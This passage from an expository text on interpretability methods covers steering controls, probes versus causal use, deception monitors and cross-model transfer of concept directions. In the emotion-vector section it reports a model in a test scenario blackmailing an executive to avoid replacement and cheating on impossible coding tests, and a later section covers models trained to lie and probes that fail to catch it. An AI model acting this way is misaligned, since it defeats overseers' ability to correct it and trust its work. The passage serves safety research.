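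In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check may reject good directions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The first objection is a good reason not to dismiss a direction just because part of it has no effect on later layers, since that is probably true of most directions. But it doesn't make the swap in the example better evidence about normal behaviour. A direction that fails the check needs further tests, for example of whether the edited activations resemble real ones and whether ablating the direction changes ordinary answers.

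### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only considers linear subspaces. If a model stores a concept in a more complicated form, a researcher might instead pass the activation through a learned invertible function φ, swap one of the resulting numbers, and convert back with φ⁻¹.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that if φ can be any such function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network can be aligned with every algorithm. Suppose the email model has memorised the right answer to each email and never works out whether anyone is angry. A sufficiently flexible φ can still label every activation with an anger value and a topic. When the researcher changes the anger value from "calm" to "angry" and keeps the topic "parcel", φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the model say "parcels manager". The swap succeeds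 because φ itself contains a lookup table for the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this with language models that had random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though the models couldn't do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which are much less able to act as a lookup table. But this assumes that the model represents the concept linearly, and the strong version of that hypothesis is probably false. Sutter and colleagues regard this as a dilemma, because without some assumption about how models encode information, there is no principled way to limit the map's complexity.

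Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to compute something, recommend using generalisation and prediction to address such questions. For example, a map trained on emails about parcels and bills should also predict what happens when the researcher swaps anger into an email about a refund, which a lookup table built from the training emails could not do.

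The most practical answer is to compare several searches with the same kind of map. If the map can align the anger algorithm just as well with an untrained copy of the model, or align a false algorithm just as well with the trained model, its success isn't evidence that the model uses the concept of anger. Researchers make the same comparison when they test a probe on an untrained network.

### Controls

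The remaining rival explanation is that the model would have reacted in a similar way to almost any change. Each of these controls changes one thing about the intervention or measures one kind of general damage:

| Control | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | The model reacts to being disturbed, whatever the direction |
| A direction for another concept | The effect comes from something both concepts share, such as being pleasant |
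| The same direction at the wrong layer or position | The researcher may have found a general way of disturbing the output |
| Equal side effects on neutral text | The stronger effect comes from a larger push |
| Coherence of the output | The behaviour changed because the model can no longer write or reason properly |

Random directions are the easiest control to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it hardly affects anything the model represents. Cho and colleagues steered with a random direction and with its component perpendicular to the correctness direction, but in a space this large the two are nearly identical. A harder control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, scaled to the length of the direction being tested. This difference contains the kinds of variation found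 in real activations but no consistent concept.

*Echoes of Deeds*, a study of whether accounts of past moral behaviour affect a model's choices, uses a demanding version of the other-concept control. A push towards "morally good" might work simply because it is favourable. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) therefore compares it with a direction from accounts that are favourable but not moral, at the same layers, positions and strength. The measure of moral specificity is

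specificity = effect of the moral direction − effect of the favourable direction

If the moral direction raised the probability of the kinder choice by 20 percentage points and the favourable direction raised it by 15, only 5 points of the increase would be specifically moral.

Two pushes of equal length can do different amounts of damage, so it is better to match directions by their side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Reading the outputs is still necessary. For instance, a push might reduce the number of refusals because the model has started to write gibberish.

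Another test compares candidate directions with random ones without measuring any particular behaviour. A model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions if it uses directions that are only roughly perpendicular. Each active concept then spills over slightly onto others. If the model also computes with concepts stored this way, it needs to suppress the spillover without suppressing the concepts, which is called feature-specific error correction. The model should therefore react more readily to a push along one of its own concept directions than along a mixture of two.

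The researcher finds how far she has to push along each direction alone before the later activations change by a chosen amount. For a mixture, she expresses the push along each direction as a fraction of that distance, a and b, and finds the exponent p for which

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the mixture works as well as the pure directions. If p is greater than 2, the mixture needs a larger push than they do. In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged about 2.4 for mean differences between matched texts and close to 2 for random directions and for differences between random texts. The result for mean differences recurred in five models from other families. The effect is small. At p = 2.4, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than at p = 2. A direction can also pass the test without behaving like a concept in other respects. And the test can't show that the label is right, because it doesn't use the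 label.

### Moral foundations without the controls

Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations illustrates what remains open without these controls, because it reports causal effects but describes them as "preliminary, uncontrolled". The study used 32 pairs of sentences to extract one direction for each of the six foundations, matching each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

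The probes detected the foundations almost perfectly. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, that Reblitz-Richardson treated in the same way, so the moral directions have something in common. But when six non-moral concepts shared a single set of neutral sentences, their average cosine was 0.53, so the choice of contrast examples can affect the cosine more than the concepts do. The study found no sign of the two groups of foundations that the theory predicts, but there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not have been below 0.10.

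None of this shows that the model uses the directions. Reblitz-Richardson removed one foundation's direction at a time from OLMo-2 7B and measured how much worse the model's continuations of 48 prompts became. Specificity, the effect on prompts about that foundation minus the effect on prompts about the others, went from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. The negative values mean that continuations of prompts about the removed foundation got worse by more than continuations of the other prompts.

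This comparison between foundations already rules out the possibility that ablation damages performance equally on all prompts. However, ablation changes an activation by an amount equal to its score along the direction. If prompts about care score 3 on the care direction and other prompts score 1, ablation changes the activations for the care prompts three times as much. Larger changes usually do more damage, so any direction on which the care prompts score highly, such as one for hospital vocabulary, could produce the same pattern. A random direction doesn't test for this unless the researcher also matches the size of the change on each group of prompts.

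Steering gave the following results:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 3.59 |

The effect grows steadily with the strength, as expected if the direction matters, but a direction that merely raised the probability of hospital words would also produce this pattern. The two largest effects come from the two highest strengths, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a strength of 20 takes the activations outside their normal range. At strengths of 1 and 2, the effect is at most 5% of the largest effect.

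The right label might also be "emotionally charged" rather than "moral", since most of the moral sentences are both. To distinguish the two, a researcher would extract directions from emotional but non-moral sentences paired with matched neutral ones, then steer with those directions. Reblitz-Richardson identifies these sentence pairs as the missing control for the component that the directions share.

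*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models along concept directions for five moral foundations and found that their answers to a standard moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. In four of the models, it also steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features most associated with each foundation. These features had a larger effect than the concept direction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on one way of extracting directions. But questionnaire answers are a narrow kind of behaviour, and a direction that made the model agree with every statement could also raise the scores. It is more informative to compare how much each direction changes answers about its own foundation with how much it changes answers about the others.

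### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues directly tested a human-made list of concepts by checking whether their emotion vectors affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. To reduce confounding, they first removed from the vectors the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

One experiment measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. The researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector on that activity, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector. The researchers then added one vector at a time to the activations on half of the activities and left the other half unchanged.

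Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then win about 77% of its comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the correlation between an emotion's original relation to preference and its steering effect was 0.85. This is much stronger evidence than one successful steering result, because general damage to the model wouldn't sort 35 emotions into the right order. But many of the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so a single pleasant-to-unpleasant direction might produce much of the same pattern. The push was also large, at half the length of a typical activation.

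The second experiment used much smaller pushes, 5% of the typical length. The model played an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
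| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Other emotions served as controls. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. "Angry" increased blackmail at low strengths and reduced it at high ones. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage, so the lower rate of blackmail didn't mean that the model was behaving better.

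A third experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". Steering towards "calm" reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one transcript where steering towards "desperate" led to cheating, the text showed no sign of emotion.

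Together these results are strong evidence of sufficiency, across several behaviours and with steering in both directions, but weaker evidence of necessity. Steering away from "desperate" can push its score below the ordinary level, so the fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% doesn't show that ordinary desperation caused the original 22%. Prompts that produced more blackmail did activate the "desperate" vector more strongly, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. To test it, a researcher could set the score to its average on neutral text and see how much blackmail remains, or swap the score between a version of the prompt that often leads to blackmail and one that rarely does.

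The label "desperate" could still be too narrow. Steering towards "desperate" had similar effects to steering away from "calm", so the relevant variable may be general agitation rather than desperation. Emotions that are intense but not desperate, such as excitement, are the most useful comparison for deciding between the two.

### Directions labelled with words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) took its labels from the model's vocabulary instead of a list of concepts. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token according to how that direction affects what the model is likely to say.

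To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's activations at the same position t′ = t or any later one. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one row per token. The row for "spider" is the direction that, on average over contexts, most increases the model's tendency to say "spider" now or later. Averaging matters because a direction might lead to "spider" in any single context for accidental reasons.

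To test whether the model uses such a direction, the researchers exchanged two of them within one activation. If V has the two word directions as its columns, they calculated the amounts c of each word in the activation, reversed their order to get c_swapped, and set

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, let the spider direction be (1, 0) and the ant direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 4 parts spider and 1 part ant is (4.6, 0.8), and exchanging the two amounts gives (3.4, 3.2). The calculation has to correct for the overlap between the directions, because projecting the original activation onto them gives 4.6 and 3.4 instead of 4 and 1.

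*J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the study, reports that the model answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered "6". The researchers had selected the directions for their effect on what the model says, so an effect on the word "spider" itself would be expected. But neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer, so the change from 8 to 6 shows that the model also used the direction in an intermediate step.

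However, the exchange often failed. Replacing the direction for France with the one for China, for example, should change the model's answers to questions about France's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges produced the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. This is far more than one would expect from an unused direction, since a model rarely answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital of France. But either the direction isn't the model's whole representation of the country, or the exchange doesn't always replace it completely.

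The label can also stand for a word rather than a concept. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", which the model was planning to use as a rhyme. Replacing the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the continuation from "coming fight" to "morning light". The direction carried a planned word, whose sound may have mattered more than its meaning. To support an entry for the concept of conflict, a researcher would need to test it with synonyms that don't rhyme.

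Another experiment, reported in *J-Space*, used a Spanish passage. When the researchers exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The model used the direction to retrieve a fact but not to choose its own language. Whether a model "uses" a concept therefore depends on the task, so an ontology entry should name the tasks on which researchers tested the concept.

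Ablation gave a similar result on a larger scale. When the researchers removed the word directions that were active at each point, performance on a controlled task that required several steps of reasoning fell nearly to zero. The model could still write fluently and do many simpler tasks, so the loss wasn't just general damage. However, stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, could also make the text incoherent. The active word directions accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained, so a list of single-token labels would miss much of what a model represents.

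## Recognising labels that are stable but unused

Some labels are stable but unused, meaning that a researcher can read them reliably but changing them doesn't change the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) gives an example from behavioural economics, where people's appetite for risk depends on whether they have cashed in an earlier gain or loss or hold it only on paper. In a Gemma model, a direction for this distinction worked on prompts that weren't used to build it, but steering with it did not reliably change how much risk the model took. The models' own choices didn't follow the human pattern either. Gemma seems to represent the distinction without using it as the human theory predicts.

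### How a label can be readable without being used

Suppose a company uses a language model to forward each email to a department, and the model decides entirely by topic. A researcher may still be able to read the writer's anger from the model's activations. The model first learned to predict text, and an angry writer's next word is easier to predict if the activations record that the writer is angry. That record may remain even when the model only has to write the name of a department.

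In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The depth, which is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this sequence), is not enough to determine which kind to close. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates correlated at 0.67 with the real depth, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point when attention to a random position was blocked.

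A label also goes unused if later layers ignore the direction that carries it. When a researcher adds a small multiple ε of a direction v to an activation, the output changes by approximately

ε (g · v)

where g is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a version of this calculation to study what gives a direction its influence. Suppose the email model's activation has two numbers, one for anger and one for topic, and the score for "billing" is three times the topic number. The gradient is then (0, 3). A push along the anger direction, (1, 0), changes the score by 0, however accurately a probe can read anger, while the same push along the topic direction, (0, 1), changes it by 3ε. In a real model the gradient varies from one input to the next, and a direction that doesn't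 affect the next token may affect a later one.

Finally, the label may only correlate with what the model uses. Suppose 90% of emails about bills are angry, compared with 10% of emails about parcels, and the two topics are equally common. A direction that represents only "about a bill" then identifies anger correctly 90% of the time. Swapping it between emails also changes the department the model chooses, which looks like evidence that the model uses anger. The researcher can expose the mistake by testing the probe on calm emails about bills and angry emails about parcels, all of which it gets wrong.

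*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a suspected cause of errors in a small language model that chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. A probe could read from the activations whether a name had appeared before, so the direction it used might have been causing the errors. If so, removing that direction should have raised accuracy. Accuracy instead fell to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much, so the information was present where the errors arose but didn't cause them.

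### Why agreement does not settle the question

Researchers can find the same unused label in several models because they test them all on the same stories, as in the earlier example of desperate characters. Using new stories or retraining a model from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, doesn't remove the problem, because the models still learn from similar text. If angry people write differently from calm people, every model that predicts text well will probably record the difference, whether or not the task being tested requires it. Agreement among ten models may therefore be closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

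*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found this kind of agreement on 80 questions about cause and effect, with prompts that contradicted common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models tested, a probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the probe results would have expected every model to answer well.

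Agreement is still useful because it rules out a result peculiar to one prompt or one model. But to support a claim that the models use the label, the researcher has to repeat both the probe and the intervention in each model.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

The parts of a model that represent a concept most stably can differ from the parts that most affect its output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared stability and causal effect in attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from other positions. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each prompt contained a few examples of one concept, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a word for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended questions in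 English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They gave two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total.

To find the heads with the most causal effect, they mismatched the examples in a prompt, so that it read "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer (here, "dirty"), averaged over all concepts and formats. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

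To find the most stable heads, they measured the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 for pairs of prompts that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. A head scores well if its outputs are similar for antonyms in English and antonyms in multiple choice, but different for antonyms and plurals in the same format. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

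The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column gives the overlap expected between the two top 100s if the rankings were unrelated, given how many heads each model has.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
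| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

In every model, the five most stable heads and the five heads with the largest causal effects had no head in common. Unrelated rankings would usually have no overlap either, so this doesn't show that stable heads tend to lack causal effects. Among the top 100 heads in each ranking, the overlap is about three times the chance level or more, so stability and causal effect are weakly associated across many heads.

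In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice ones. Concept vectors instead grouped mainly by concept, although they still carried some information about the prompt format.

If we validated an ontology by keeping the directions that stay the same across formats, we would select the concept vectors and reject the function vectors, even though the function vectors do more to produce the answers.

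However, the concept vectors are not inert. Opiełka and colleagues also steered the models on prompts that mixed two tasks, with three examples of one concept followed by two translations from English into French. Given the word "salty" after a mixture of antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B preferred the French translation and gave the English antonym "sweet" only a 2% probability. Adding an antonym vector had these effects:

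| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Beginnings of French words rise by 31 and 27 points | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

Across all concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had a weaker effect, but it more often persisted when the format changed. They did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already presents rather than start one.

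Neither result settles whether the models normally use the concept vectors. The steering multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which shows that later layers can respond to them but not that they matter at their ordinary strength. But replacing one head at a time would miss heads that work only in combination, because if a task needs two heads, restoring either one alone has no effect.

To check whether replacing outputs within one format had favoured heads tied to that format, Opiełka and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 70B with outputs moved between formats, in all six combinations. The test identified none of the top five concept-vector heads. The two combinations with multiple-choice prompts as the target provide little evidence, because no head in either raised the right answer's probability by more than about 2 percentage points.

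Researchers have suggested that the stable heads might detect a concept and pass it on to the influential heads, or might be a backup that ordinarily does nothing. A researcher could test this by disabling all the stable heads at once, first on their own and then along with the influential ones. If the stable heads are a backup, disabling them should matter only when the influential heads are disabled too. If they pass the concept on, disabling them alone should change the influential heads' outputs.

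### The parts of a truth probe

A probe can read a direction that the model uses and still mislead us about which parts of that direction matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. The model was told to answer wrongly when judging factual statements, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

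They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, and w is the probe's direction, the probe's score is approximately

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + …

One ranking ordered the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. Another ordered them by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

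Next, they removed features that were high in both rankings, an equal number that were high only in the probe's ranking, or an equal number of random ones. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five resamples | Separate statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
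| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 27% figure comes from removing 54 features, and the 13% figure from removing 16. The difference is smaller on statements not used in the rankings, but the order is the same. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so general damage did not cause the changes. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the model more honest either.

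The model does use what the probe detects, since removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. The problem was that the probe's ranking did not account for how active each feature is. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 adds 0.6. Removing 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues chose using both activity and alignment changed 17.6% of answers. Their evidence covers one layer of one model, but it is a good reason not to infer which features a model uses from a probe's weights alone.

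### Reading and use at different layers

A model can also show the opposite mismatch, where it depends on an activation from which a probe reads the concept poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer that counts objects in pictures. The model divides each picture into patches and computes an activation for each one. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information about the whole picture and produces the answer. They trained the model on pictures of one to ten black shapes until it counted them perfectly.

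In one experiment, Huang and Chang used two pictures, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A, which looked the same in both. When they copied A's middle-layer activation from the first picture into the second, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The activation must therefore have carried information about the rest of the first picture, although probes were poor at reading the total number of objects from object patches at those layers. In the final layers, probes could read the total from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

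The CLS token showed a different mismatch. Probes reached about 90% accuracy on it by the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the CLS token is still receiving information from the patches in the middle layers, so a copied value has little lasting effect. On this account, it has received the information needed for the answer by the final layers, and the count recorded in the patches no longer affects the answer.

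This one small model provides an example of every combination of reading and use:

| Result | Example in the counting model | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | CLS token, final layers | Swap the concept while keeping its closest rivals fixed, to check that the label is right |
| Readable only | Object patches, final layers | Train a new probe after the ablation to see whether the concept is really gone, then test other layers and behaviours |
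| Used but not readable | Object patches, middle layers | Try more examples, a nonlinear probe and a different definition of the concept |
| Neither | CLS token, early layers | Check that the model can do the task, then search other layers and positions before dropping the entry |

A different definition might fit the object patches in the middle layers better. Copying one object's activation from a picture of three objects into a picture that contained only that object raised the model's answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The patches may carry a rough count, which a probe for the exact total would read badly. The probe may also have had too little data, since the training set had 750 pictures and each activation has 768 numbers.

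An entry's place in the table can depend on the layer, so testing only the layer where the probe works best isn't enough. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could read a distinction between vision and language along one direction in all of the first 16 layers of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect at a single layer. The probe was perfectly accurate at that layer, but its accuracy would not have been enough to identify the layer.

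### Checking a verdict of "unused"

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates how a second copy of a concept can mislead an ablation test. In its example, an activation stores the same value twice, such as (1, 1) for yes and (−1, −1) for no. If the probe reads the first number and the researcher removes it, the second still encodes the answer, and a model that relies on the second will behave as before.

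Jiang therefore trained a new probe after each ablation. In one small network that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the ablation and 98.8% after, so the ablation had not removed the information.

On this task and a task about reordering objects, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Iterative nullspace projection, with a limit of 100 directions, removed a larger subspace and eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%. Most of the representations that had looked unused were therefore needed.

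One network met the test for an unused label. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The network still solved the task. This result applies only to one layer and to information that a linear probe can read.

The method fails when it has to remove too many dimensions. On a bracket task, it removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size eliminated 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance. In this situation, a researcher should compare smaller subspaces, as Jiang did with 32 dimensions, and report the smallest effect the test could have detected. If no answer changes in 100 independent trials, the true rate of change could still be about 3%.

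Another problem is that the model may use the concept for something the test didn't measure. In the bracket networks, removing the depth directions left accuracy intact, but further tests by Sharma and colleagues indicated that these directions help determine where the model attends. Sharma and colleagues still describe depth as causally unnecessary, which fits the ablation, but calling it "unused" would be too strong.

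In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated features that support a probe's score from features that support the next token. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that supported only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next tokens. Removing the features that supported only the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed 25% of the next tokens.

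These results are striking, but they cover only the prediction of a single token. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult, where the model next predicts the harmless word "removed". The model's representation of the insult might not affect that prediction but could still affect whether the model later repeats the insult, summarises it or refuses to continue.

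Ding and Zhang found that the result depended on the behaviour tested, even within one kind of question. When they erased the direction for the supported answer in Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference between the model's predictions for paired ordinary questions with opposite answers shrank by 96%. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect. On the questions that contradicted common sense, however, pushing the activation along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

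### Whether a monitor needs causal use

A label can be useful for detecting deception even if the model doesn't use it. A probe can warn of deception by reading a by-product of it, provided the by-product accompanies deception in the situations where researchers will rely on the probe. A researcher who wants to explain the deception, or prevent it by changing the activation, also needs evidence that the label plays a causal role in the model.

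*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily that condition can fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe built only from those conversations can't tell them apart.

Jayabahu tested such a probe on versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to lie to every rival. When trained only on conversations with allies, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly in the wrong order. It failed this way in all three training runs, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the problem. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, which shows that the truth was still readable, although they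 had about twice as many examples and may have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt.

Accuracy on familiar cases also didn't predict which probes would fail on unfamiliar ones. For one version of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Requiring causal use would not have solved this problem. The failed probe's scores followed the answer the model was about to give, which a model plausibly has to represent in order to answer. A model can therefore use a direction that is still a bad truth monitor. Tests of a truth monitor should include examples of the deception it is meant to catch.

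Causal use can still make a monitor more durable. If a behaviour depends on a direction, further training can't remove the direction without changing the behaviour, unless the model has another way to produce the behaviour. If the direction is an unused by-product, training could remove it while the behaviour stays the same.

The correlation can also break without any change to the model. Suppose the company uses the "about a bill" direction from the earlier example to flag angry emails, with 90% accuracy. It then fixes its billing errors, but its couriers go on strike. Now 20% of emails about bills and 80% of emails about parcels are angry, so the monitor's accuracy falls to 20%. A probe for "about a bill" would work as well as before, so the company would notice the failure only by checking a fresh sample of emails for anger.

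## Why the same concepts might or might not recur in another model

Suppose an anger direction has passed every test in one model, and a researcher wants to use the same ontology entry in a second model. She can either re-extract the direction in the second model or map it over from the first, and success means something different for each method.

### Re-extraction and mapping

If a researcher uses the same definition and example texts to extract a direction from the second model, and that direction passes the same tests, she has found the concept again. But she has learned little about whether the two models arrange their concepts alike, because she hasn't compared their activations.

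Mapping does compare them. The researcher runs many ordinary texts through both models and learns a function that predicts the second model's activations from the first model's. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a simple function is enough for models that split text into the same tokens and learn from the same data:

h₂(x) ≈ A h₁(x) + b

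Here h₁ and h₂ are the two models' activations on a text x, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text. Bello and colleagues suggest this could happen if both models use the same features at the same strengths, even though each has room for only part of the full set.

If the anger direction still works after being converted from one model to the other, anger has a corresponding position in both models, so a map learned from recipes and news reports also works for anger. The texts used to learn the map have to leave anger out, because otherwise the map could have learned where anger goes from them.

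Directions for reading a concept and directions for steering it convert differently between models. Suppose the second model stores the same two numbers as the first but doubles the second one. The steering direction (1, 1) then becomes (1, 2), but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5) to keep its scores the same. The original probe scores the activation (3, 4) as 7, and the converted probe gives the same score to the second model's version, (3, 8). If the probe were converted like the steering direction, to (1, 2), it would score (3, 8) as 19.

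Mapping can fail where re-extraction succeeds. The second model may relate anger to other concepts differently, or the texts used to learn the map may contain too little emotion to make it reliable for anger. Neither method removes confounds. If the original direction partly represents exclamation marks, re-extraction from the same texts will probably pick them up again, and an accurate map will transfer the same confound to the second model.

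### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should capture the world that produced both.

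"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. If this hypothesis is right, the same list of concepts should transfer better between models as they improve.

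They prove convergence for an idealised world that meets these conditions:

- The world is a sequence of distinct events.
- Each event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either.
- The model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random.
- It has enough data and capacity to do this as well as possible.

The model's vectors f for two observations a and b then satisfy

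f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. If thunder and rain occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. Because each event has exactly one image and one sentence, this number is the same for the images of thunder and rain as for the sentences about them. A vision model and a language model would therefore agree on every dot product, apart from the constant. After subtracting each model's average vector, a researcher could turn one model's vectors into the other's by a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and mapping would work perfectly.

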